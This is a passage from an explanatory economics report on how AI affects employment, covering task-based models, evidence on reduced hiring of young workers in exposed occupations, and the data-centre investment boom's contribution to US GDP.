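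Suppose a business deal succeeds only if the contract is sound and the negotiation goes well. If half of all contracts are sound and a lawyer negotiates well 80 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of deals succeed. A better lawyer, who negotiates well 90 per cent of the time, raises this to 45 per cent. If AI makes every contract sound, the better lawyer raises the share of successful deals from 80 to 90 per cent, a gain of ten points instead of five, so clients should be willing to pay more for the same skill. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) likewise concluded that automation displaces labour on some tasks but raises the reward for skill on the rest.

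Automation also gives people more time for their remaining tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker's output as the quality of each task multiplied together. A consultant who divides 40 hours equally among four tasks spends 10 hours on each. If AI takes over one task at the same quality, the consultant has about 13 hours for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of those tasks improves by a third and output is about 2.4 times as high (4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3). Even if AI does its task only half as well as the consultant did, output rises by 19 per cent. In practice the gains would probably be much smaller, since the thirteenth hour spent on a task improves it less than the third hour does.

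AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb concluded that measures of exposure overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. An occupation with 50 per cent exposure need not lose half its jobs, and could gain some.

The number of bank tellers in the United States grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, even though cash machines took over some of their work. The number of cash machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Autor, drawing on Bessen's research, reported that the average branch had over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. But branches became cheaper to run, and the number in cities rose by more than 40 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Cash machines do not explain all of the growth in teller jobs, because deregulation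 also encouraged banks to open branches. Tellers also became a smaller share of the workforce.

Complementarity offers less protection to people whose jobs consist of only a few tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, compares truck drivers with management consultants. A consultant does research, analyses data, prepares presentations and advises clients, so AI can take over several tasks and still leave work for a person. A long-haul driver mostly drives, so little of the job is left if the truck can drive itself, even though standard measures rate the consultant as more exposed to AI.

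Firms also have the strongest reason to automate the last task in a job. Suppose automating any one task costs $10 million. A firm that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still has to pay someone to do the other 19, but a firm that automates the only task left saves the whole salary. A worker's value can therefore rise for years as AI takes over other tasks, then fall suddenly, so rising pay in a partly automated occupation is poor evidence that its jobs are safe. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) found the same reversal in a model of the whole economy, where demand for human work rises under partial automation and falls once complex tasks are fully automated.

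AI can also take over steps that a person does better, because handing work back and forth takes time and a firm may prefer to let AI complete several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that AI performs steps in such chains, and that jobs use it less when the steps it could do are scattered. If AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains, it could take over many of the tasks that now keep people in these jobs.

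### What determines total employment

AI could do 10 per cent of today's work without 10 per cent of workers losing their jobs, because the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. Economists call the assumption that it is fixed the lump of labour fallacy. The economist David Schloss popularised the term in 1891, according to Moresapien's *Lump of Labour Fallacy*.

When automation saves people money, they spend it on other things, which creates work elsewhere. If AI cuts a family's legal and tax bills by $400, the family might spend the money on restaurant meals and physiotherapy. That would create work for cooks and physiotherapists even as lawyers lost some. Similarly, cars destroyed the jobs of stable hands but created customers for motels and fast-food restaurants. Agriculture employed 41 per cent of US workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, yet the share of the population in paid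 work rose over the century.

People can also choose to work less. Autor calculated that an average US worker in 2015 could earn the average 1915 income by working about 17 weeks a year. Most people preferred to consume more, but they also took longer holidays and retired earlier. Baker (2026) pointed out in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang* that working hours are not fixed. If AI reduces the amount of work by 10 per cent, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 36 would keep the same number of people employed, although they would need higher hourly pay to maintain their income.

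In the long run, total employment therefore depends mainly on how many people want to work. Over a few years, it also depends on total spending. Layoffs can reduce spending, as in Citrini's scenario, but central banks and governments can raise it. In 1966, a US government commission on automation summed up its findings as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It judged that the general level of demand had by far the most influence on how many people were unemployed and for how long.

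This argument depends on policymakers responding well, which is harder when inflation is high. In late 2026 the Federal Reserve had room to lower its interest rate, but inflation was well above its target, so it was more likely to raise the rate. If AI caused large layoffs while something else kept inflation high, the Federal Reserve would have to choose which problem to address first.

Extra spending also helps only if displaced workers can do the jobs it creates. If software developers lose their jobs and hospitals need nurses, lower interest rates may raise nurses' pay without putting any developers back to work. Some would have to retrain, move house or accept lower pay. Bessen warned that this "might be highly disruptive" even if total employment remains high. Research on industrial robots suggests that such adjustment is incomplete. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026),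 Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in a US local labour market by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Gains elsewhere may have offset these losses nationally, but they would have done little for people who could not move.

Wages may not adjust as easily as the theory assumes, either. Standard estimates of how firms and workers respond to pay imply that, in a competitive labour market, a 10 per cent fall in demand for a group's labour should reduce its hours by no more than 5 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues found that hours fell by 8.2 per cent when a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks. They suspect that real labour markets are less competitive than their model. Some firms, for example, pay more than the wage needed to attract workers, and may cut jobs before pay.

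The speed of displacement matters as much as its size. If AI displaces 1 per cent of the labour force each year and each person needs six months to find another job, it adds about 0.5 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If each person took a year to find work, AI would have to displace 6 per cent of the labour force a year, or about 10 million people, to raise the rate from 4 to 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range. If retraining took two years, 3 per cent a year would be enough. Mass unemployment is therefore possible even if nearly everyone eventually finds a job, but only if AI displaces workers very quickly or they take a very long time to find new work.

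### New tasks and falling pay

In the past, new tasks created much of the demand for displaced workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites research by Autor and colleagues showing that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as recent examples.

Amodei's point that AI may also do the new tasks is perhaps the most serious objection to relying on this history. A bank that automates its loan checks, for example, might use a second AI system to audit the first. The task model does not rule this out, because it assumes that people do the new tasks and that each group of workers has some tasks no machine can do. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether AI will create new tasks for people.

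Even then, human work might disappear slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that improves as it collects data and can eventually automate everything, but the share of tasks that people do declines gradually. In the model, output grows explosively while wages stagnate in the long run. Unlike in the forecast of mass unemployment, people can keep working, but without sharing much of the growth.

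Pay can also fall for one large group while the average rises. Acemoglu and colleagues simulated automation that affects only workers whose highest qualification is a college degree and raises the economy's productivity by 1 per cent. Everyone still had a job, and average wages rose by about 1.5 per cent. Other groups gained between 3 and 8 per cent, but the college graduates' wages fell by almost 28 per cent. Their loss would be smaller if AI saved more money on each task, because automating fewer tasks would then produce the same productivity gain.

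The rise in average pay depends on competitive markets, production that can expand without becoming less efficient, and enough capital to meet demand at a steady price. If chips or electricity are scarce, their owners can take part of the gain that would otherwise go to workers. Pay also depends on how easily firms can replace people with AI. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above about 3, meaning that when the cost of labour relative to AI rises by 1 per cent, firms increase their use of AI relative to labour by more than 3 per cent.

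The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth mainly to policies that have weakened workers' bargaining power, and little of it to technology. Low unemployment normally strengthens that power, because a worker who is refused a raise can take a better offer elsewhere. When few firms are hiring, as in 2026, such offers are rare, and a worker may accept a fall in real pay to keep a job.

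## Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI

If AI is displacing workers, employment should fall first in the occupations whose tasks it can do. Economists have tested this by comparing employment in these occupations and others since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the United States and France, total employment has held up so far, but firms are hiring fewer young people into the most exposed jobs. In the United States, this hiring shortfall could account for at most about one percentage point of the unemployment rate, and probably much less.

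### Measures of exposure and use

AI exposure describes what AI could do, which can differ greatly from what employers use it for. Many US studies take their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024), which rates the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task has direct exposure if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It has indirect exposure if the model would need extra software to do this. The score most studies use is

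exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 is the share of tasks with direct exposure and E2 the share with indirect exposure. If an accountant has ten tasks, and AI could speed up three directly and four with extra software, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The score does not show whether AI would replace the accountant or help them, or whether the firm has bought any AI at all.

Other measures are based on how people actually use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index estimates what share of conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks. It also separates automation, where Claude does the task, from complementary use, where Claude helps a person do it. But the index covers only one company's models, and users may not work in the occupation whose tasks they ask about. Someone who asks Claude to draft a contract may be a lawyer, a lawyer's client or a student.

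Businesses and workers use AI much less than exposure scores suggest they could. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), but the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

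French firms appear to be further ahead, partly because the French survey leaves out the smallest firms and counts those that are only experimenting. Genre and Parpais (2026) reported that 67 per cent of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in the year. Of the firms using it, 31 per cent had already seen productivity gains. A lack of uses for the technology was a common obstacle, cited by 38 per cent.

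Low use of AI makes the employment studies harder to interpret. If AI has had little effect on jobs so far, that could be because it displaces few workers or because most firms have barely started using it. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because adoption is modest and too little time has passed.

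### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

Payroll data show no sign of mass job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. The payroll study cites earlier work by the Yale Budget Lab (2025) as also finding no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish administrative records and found small effects, as reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Both earlier studies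 predate much more capable AI systems, so the payroll data are a better guide to 2026.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there are now about 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Since 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. About half of this gap comes from growth in the other jobs. A year earlier, the same measure showed a gap of 15 per cent.

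Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. This is evidence against a general fall in demand for those occupations' output, which would normally affect experienced staff too. Firms often give beginners tasks that can be learned from textbooks, and AI may be better at these than at tasks that require years of practice.

The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay changed little with exposure, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs.

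Employment growth also varied with the type of AI use. For each standard deviation increase in automation (roughly the typical difference between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use had no clear association with young people's employment and a small positive association with that of workers over 40. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners and helping experienced staff, but occupations with more automation may also differ in other ways.

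The result's main weakness is that it looks much smaller in national data. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey's margin of error was large enough that there may have been no gap.

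The survey and the payroll sample give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes to the survey's population estimates explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found work at new or small firms, which the payroll sample mostly misses. The effect on white-collar industries is therefore fairly well supported, but applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole economy is probably a mistake.

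The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research noted similar declines in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* also describes the effect on total US employment as muted, but cites growing evidence of harm to junior workers.

### France, Ireland and Canada

The best French evidence comes from Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026. They combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' AI use. To measure exposure, they had a language model rate the tasks in each occupation, considering whether they need expertise, physical presence and human contact.

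Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The fall in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed.

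Hiring can therefore fall much more than employment does. Suppose firms have 100 young employees, and each year they hire 30 and lose 30. If hires fall by 28 per cent, to about 22, and departures fall by 23 per cent, to about 23, employment shrinks by only one or two people a year. If departures stayed at 30, it would shrink by eight. People who already have jobs are nearly as secure as before, but those looking for a first job have far fewer openings.

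The main difficulty is telling cause from effect. AI may have led firms to hire less, leaving employees with fewer jobs to move to. Or, for other reasons, employees may have become reluctant to leave, so firms needed fewer replacements. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. About 4.5 million French employees work in the most exposed jobs, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026). The missing hires therefore equal about 1.7 per cent of that workforce a year, before counting the fall in departures.

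An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo similarly found that AI had affected employment mainly through hiring and entry into work, and much less by displacing existing staff.

The evidence for other causes is stronger in Canada. Young Canadians are struggling to find work, but a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little AI exposure. This suggests a common cause, such as a weak economy, though AI could still have made the decline worse in exposed jobs.

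*The Weakest Link*, a study of the Canadian youth labour market, also points to a broad problem. It puts the unemployment rate of 15- to 19-year-olds above 20 per cent in mid-2026, and few people that age would be doing the office work most exposed to AI. Weak hiring explained more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment, and layoffs stayed fairly low.

Statistics Canada's earlier study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the recovery after the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien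 à l’IA* also found little sign of a large effect, but it found hints that some people were having more difficulty getting work in the most exposed occupations.

### Comparisons between sectors and countries

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has published two broader comparisons. In the first, *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that employment still grew in US sectors with high AI exposure, but by about 0.8 percentage points less than in those with low exposure. For example, if employment grew by 2 per cent in the less exposed sectors, it grew by 1.2 per cent in the more exposed ones.

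They measure a sector's exposure by the share of data scientists in its workforce. This may identify the sectors best able to adopt AI, but it could miss those where AI replaces the most work. A call-centre company might employ no data scientists even though AI can answer many of its calls. It is also unclear when the comparison starts, because the text uses the third quarter of 2023 and the chart uses a year later. Both end in the third quarter of 2025.

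In the second comparison, between countries, unemployment rose by about 0.75 percentage points from 2023 to 2025 in those that scored highly on an index of AI preparedness, and was flat in those with low scores. The index measures conditions that make AI easier to adopt rather than how much AI firms use. Countries with high scores also tend to be richer, and their interest rates, migration and recovery from the pandemic may have differed too. The US unemployment rate has since fallen to 4.0 per cent while AI use has grown, so the pattern may not have lasted even in a leading AI country.

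Firms' expectations for employment are mixed. Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturers and service firms using AI more intensively expected faster employment growth, while construction and trade showed no clear pattern. Growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, so this does not prove that AI creates jobs. Genre and Parpais found that firms in France expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

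### Other explanations for the gap

Several things besides AI changed in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. A US tax change also made software development more expensive.

**Interest rates.** Higher rates reduce hiring most in industries that depend on borrowing, such as construction, which has low AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations sensitive to interest rates were generally less exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the employment decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed fifth, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects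 industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

The gap does not seem to come mainly from technology companies correcting their earlier over-hiring. It was almost the same when the researchers excluded computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms.

Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By late 2022 this fall had erased the pandemic gain, and it went on to take relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. A correction after over-hiring can explain the early decline, but does not easily explain why the decline continued for more than three years. In Canada, the Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of people in their twenties working in well-paid, exposed jobs had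 slipped since 2022, but only after a sharp rise.

**Tax rules.** From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent the money. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers could owe tax despite making no profit. This may well have reduced the hiring of programmers, but it cannot easily explain fewer jobs for receptionists or customer service staff. The gap also appears outside technology firms and computer occupations, which is evidence against the tax change as the main cause.

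**Outsourcing and remote work.** A job that someone can do from home may also be easier to move abroad, and beginners may learn less when their colleagues are not in the office. The payroll data do not show directly whether firms moved work overseas, but the gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from differences between the datasets.

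Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now entering work. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline from 18 to 9 percentage points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

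This adjustment may not be right, however. AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so it may be hurting graduate jobs, in which case removing the effect of education would also remove part of the effect of AI. A problem specific to graduates would also not explain why the gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree.

AI has probably contributed to the gap, given that the gap closely tracks automation and has lasted so long. The share of the 19 per cent due to AI is unknown, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the figure as an estimate of AI's effect.

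### From one group to the whole workforce

A 19 per cent shortfall sounds difficult to reconcile with 4.0 per cent unemployment, but it applies to a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the workers in the payroll sample. In November 2022, about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Taking 10 per cent as the upper limit, the calculation is

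10% × 57% = 5.7% of all workers

5.7% × 19% = 1.1% of all jobs

About 163.6 million people in the United States had jobs in November 2026, so the shortfall would be about 1.8 million jobs if the sample represented the whole country. If everyone who would have held one of those jobs were now looking for work, they would account for 1.0 percentage point of the 4.0 per cent unemployment rate.

Even this figure is almost certainly too high. It would mean that about a quarter of all unemployed people were young people missing out on these jobs. Many have found other work, since young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10 per cent. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent, which is less than 0.2 per cent of all jobs. Others may have stayed in education or stopped looking for work.

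The estimate also depends on how much of the 19 per cent gap is real across the country and unrelated to education:

| Assumed shortfall in young people's exposed jobs | Missing jobs | Most it could add to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, as in the payroll data | 1.8 million | 1.0 points |
| 9.5%, if education explains half | 0.9 million | 0.5 points |
| 3.2%, if the national gap is one sixth as large | 0.3 million | 0.2 points |

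The last row is only a rough guide. It applies the ratio between the national survey and the payroll data for 2022 to 2024, which is 2.2 points to 13.2. If half of the people affected found other jobs, each figure in the last column would halve again. Ordinary changes in hiring, migration or retirement could easily hide effects of this size, so the national unemployment rate is a poor way to detect them.

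The current evidence is far from the forecast of mass unemployment. By the same arithmetic, if every 22- to 25-year-old in an exposed occupation lost their job and found no other, about 9.3 million more people would be unemployed. The unemployment rate would rise to about 9.5 per cent, just below Amodei's range of 10 to 20 per cent. To reach that range, AI would have to displace large numbers of experienced workers too.

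### What the start of mass displacement would look like

An early sign would be the gap spreading to older workers, and there are already hints of this among people aged 26 to 30. In the sample that follows firms from 2018, this age group's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 5 percentage points behind its employment in the least exposed fifth, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap was about 7 points and statistically significant, but adjusting for education reduced it to about 1 point.

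Some spread to older age groups could occur simply because people age. A graduate who cannot find an office job at 23 may still lack, at 27, the experience that employers want. The shortfall would then move into the next age group even if AI displaced nobody who already had a job. A gap among workers in their forties would be much stronger evidence of displacement, because most of them started their careers long before generative AI.

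Another sign would be more people losing jobs in exposed occupations than in others. So far, the payroll data show fewer departures from exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California unemployment claims in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI. A similar pattern nationwide would be a reason to take the forecast much more seriously.

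Job losses would also have to be large enough to matter nationally. If exposed occupations employ 40 per cent of all workers, a 5 per cent fall in their employment within a year, across all ages, would eliminate about 3.3 million jobs. If half of those workers were still looking for work at the end of the year, unemployment would rise by about one percentage point. A fall of this size, together with rising layoffs in exposed occupations, would be a reasonable threshold for the start of mass displacement. For unemployment to come close to 10 per cent, employment in these occupations would have to fall by about 15 per cent, with none of the affected workers finding other work.

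Falling employment in exposed occupations would not by itself show mass job loss, since the people affected may find other jobs. The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 would help show whether they had. If that rate held steady, AI would be moving people into other jobs, possibly at lower pay, without causing mass unemployment.

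## The data-centre boom as a source of spending and jobs

AI also creates work, because people have to build the data centres it runs on. Spending on these centres adds to demand now, whatever AI later does to office jobs. So far it has raised US output and employment only a little, since most of the money goes on imported equipment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that US unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would be without the AI buildout and the rise in share prices that came with it.

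### How much the largest firms spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment (buildings, equipment and software that last for years) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84 per cent more than a year earlier and nearly as much as they spent in all of 2024. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These plans total about $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

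| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP | Compared with US private investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (four firms) | about $250 billion | 0.9% | 5% |
| 2025 (with Oracle) | $412 billion | 1.3% | 7% |
| 2026 (four firms' plans) | $720–740 billion | 2.2% | 13% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1 trillion | 3% | 18% |

The 2025 figures for spending and its share of GDP come from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The last column divides each year's spending by $5.5 trillion, the current level of private investment given in the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

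The figure for 2027 is a forecast, but the firms' statements support it. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google expects a significant increase. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts now predict spending of $1,131 billion for the four firms and Oracle, more than double the $495 billion they predicted in September 2025.

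These totals are an imperfect measure of the US buildout. They include spending abroad and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses. They can also omit part of the buildout because firms increasingly lease data centres, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warned in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*.

Furman used the national accounts instead. Spending in the United States on data centres, computers and communications equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Some of it would have happened anyway, because offices need computers. In the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend.

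This spending is already a larger share of the economy than the telecoms boom took in the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projected that investment would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than even the railway boom took in the nineteenth century. The projection assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of US data centres by 2032, which would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now.

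### How a dollar spent on a data centre enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is household spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on a data centre, half of it on imported chips and half on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $50 million, so GDP rises by $50 million.

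The subtraction does not mean that imported chips shrink the economy. It removes foreign production that the investment figure has already counted.

The builders then spend part of their wages. If they spend $20 million on American goods and services, GDP rises by $70 million in total. This second round of spending adds less to GDP when few workers are idle, because some of the extra demand raises prices and interest rates, which leads other people to cut back.

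The import share of data-centre spending is probably higher than half. Furman assumed about 90 per cent for computers, 80 per cent for communications equipment and 10 per cent for construction, which gives 75 per cent overall. At that share, each extra dollar of data-centre spending adds only 25 cents to GDP, before counting any further spending that results from it.

The share of spending that stays in the United States also depends on what a project buys. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, about two thirds for computing equipment and one third for land, buildings and power supply. If Furman's import shares for computers and construction apply, about $5.2 billion of this would go abroad and $3.0 billion, or 37 cents of each dollar, would stay in the United States. Buying land adds nothing to GDP, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Most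 of the domestic spending comes early, since developers put up a building before they fill it with servers.

Growth figures depend on the change in spending, not its level. If domestic AI investment rises from $10 to $20 in an economy of $1,000, and the rest of the economy grows by $10, AI accounts for half of that year's growth, though it is only about 2 per cent of the economy. If AI investment then stays at $20, it adds nothing to growth the next year, even though just as many people are building data centres.

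Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and guessed that other sectors might have grown faster, making up for about half of the lost growth.

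### Why estimates of the boom's effect differ so much

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made one of the largest estimates of AI's contribution to growth. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes to AI investment about 1.3 percentage points of the US economy's roughly 2 per cent growth over three quarters. Furman and Slok measured different things, so Furman's estimate of 0.3 per cent of GDP does not contradict Slok's.

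| Estimate | What it measures | Are imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS: 0.8% of GDP | Yearly US spending on data centres, their equipment and factories for IT goods | No |
| Furman: 2.5% of GDP | Yearly US spending on data centres and all computers and communications equipment | No |
| Apollo: 65% of growth | AI investment's share of growth over three quarters, including software | No |
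| Soto and colleagues: about a third of growth | The same kind of share for the first quarter of 2026, also including power supply | Yes |
| Furman: 0.3% of GDP | How much larger the economy is because of the increase in data-centre spending since mid-2024 | Yes |

Imports explain much of the gap between Slok's figure and the others. Slok acknowledged that the true share was "likely somewhat smaller" after subtracting foreign chips and equipment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*).

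In the first quarter of 2026 the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent. AI investment contributed 0.73 points of that after imports, or 35 per cent of growth, according to Federal Reserve economists' figures reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, the contribution was 1.18 points, or 56 per cent of growth, which is close to Slok's share.

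The difference was greater in the last quarter of 2025, when imports rose sharply. AI investment contributed 0.75 points before imports were subtracted and 0.14 points after. If the same proportions applied to Slok's 1.3 points, AI's share of growth would fall from his headline figure of 65 per cent to between 12 and 40 per cent.

AI's share of growth also changes when the government revises its figures. Six days after Slok published his estimate, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 per cent to 4.3 per cent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If AI's contribution had stayed at 1.3 percentage points, its share would have dropped to about 60 per cent. But Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to stronger AI investment, so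 AI's contribution probably rose too.

Furman's estimate is lower still because he compared the actual economy with one that had no AI boom. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to simulate an increase in data-centre spending that reached 1.3 per cent of GDP. About 1 point of this went on imports, leaving 0.3. (The 1.3 in Slok's calculation is unrelated and measures a contribution to growth over three quarters.) Furman also left out software, one of the largest items in Slok's calculation.

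The model has weaknesses. Households and firms in it form their expectations from past patterns, so the prospect of AI making them richer doesn't lead them to spend more now. Furman also left out any productivity gain from AI, and described the model as one approach among several. However, trade data suggest that the import share could be higher than 75 per cent, which would make the effect smaller.

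Furman's estimate is the most useful of these for judging the effect on jobs, because employment depends on what Americans produce and what they would have produced without the boom. The gross figures are better for judging how much the boom adds to demand for chips and other equipment, including imports.

### Rising share prices and household spending

People who own shares tend to spend more when their shares rise in value, even if they sell none, which economists call the wealth effect. The standard estimate is about 2 cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of share wealth, according to *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a briefing from the Economic Policy Institute. If a couple's retirement account grows by $100,000, they might spend $2,000 more on holidays and home repairs.

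American households own about $40 trillion of shares. If they spend an extra two cents for each dollar their shares gain, a gain of $5 trillion would raise their spending by about $100 billion, or 0.3 per cent of GDP.

By Furman's count, seven AI companies accounted for about 40 per cent of the rise in US share values since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while that of other companies rose by about half. When he added the AI share boom to his simulation, the effect on GDP rose from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the reduction in unemployment grew from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

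The share boom can matter this much because most of the money households spend at places such as restaurants and dentists' surgeries pays people in the United States, whereas most of the money spent on a server leaves the country. The Economic Policy Institute also judged the wealth effect more important than the capital spending.

The wealth effect is one way that profits from AI return to workers as spending, as Citadel Securities argued in the dispute over Citrini's scenario, in which they never return. But the effect is weak. A company that replaces a worker on $80,000 a year would have to become $4 million more valuable for its shareholders to spend as much as that worker did, assuming the worker spent the whole salary. Shareholders also spend less when share prices fall, so the jobs that depend on their spending are less secure than the share of GDP suggests.

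Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate. Inflation-adjusted spending stalled in October even though incomes rose, and households increased their saving from 3.6 to 4.1 per cent of income. One month of data is not enough to show that the wealth effect is fading.

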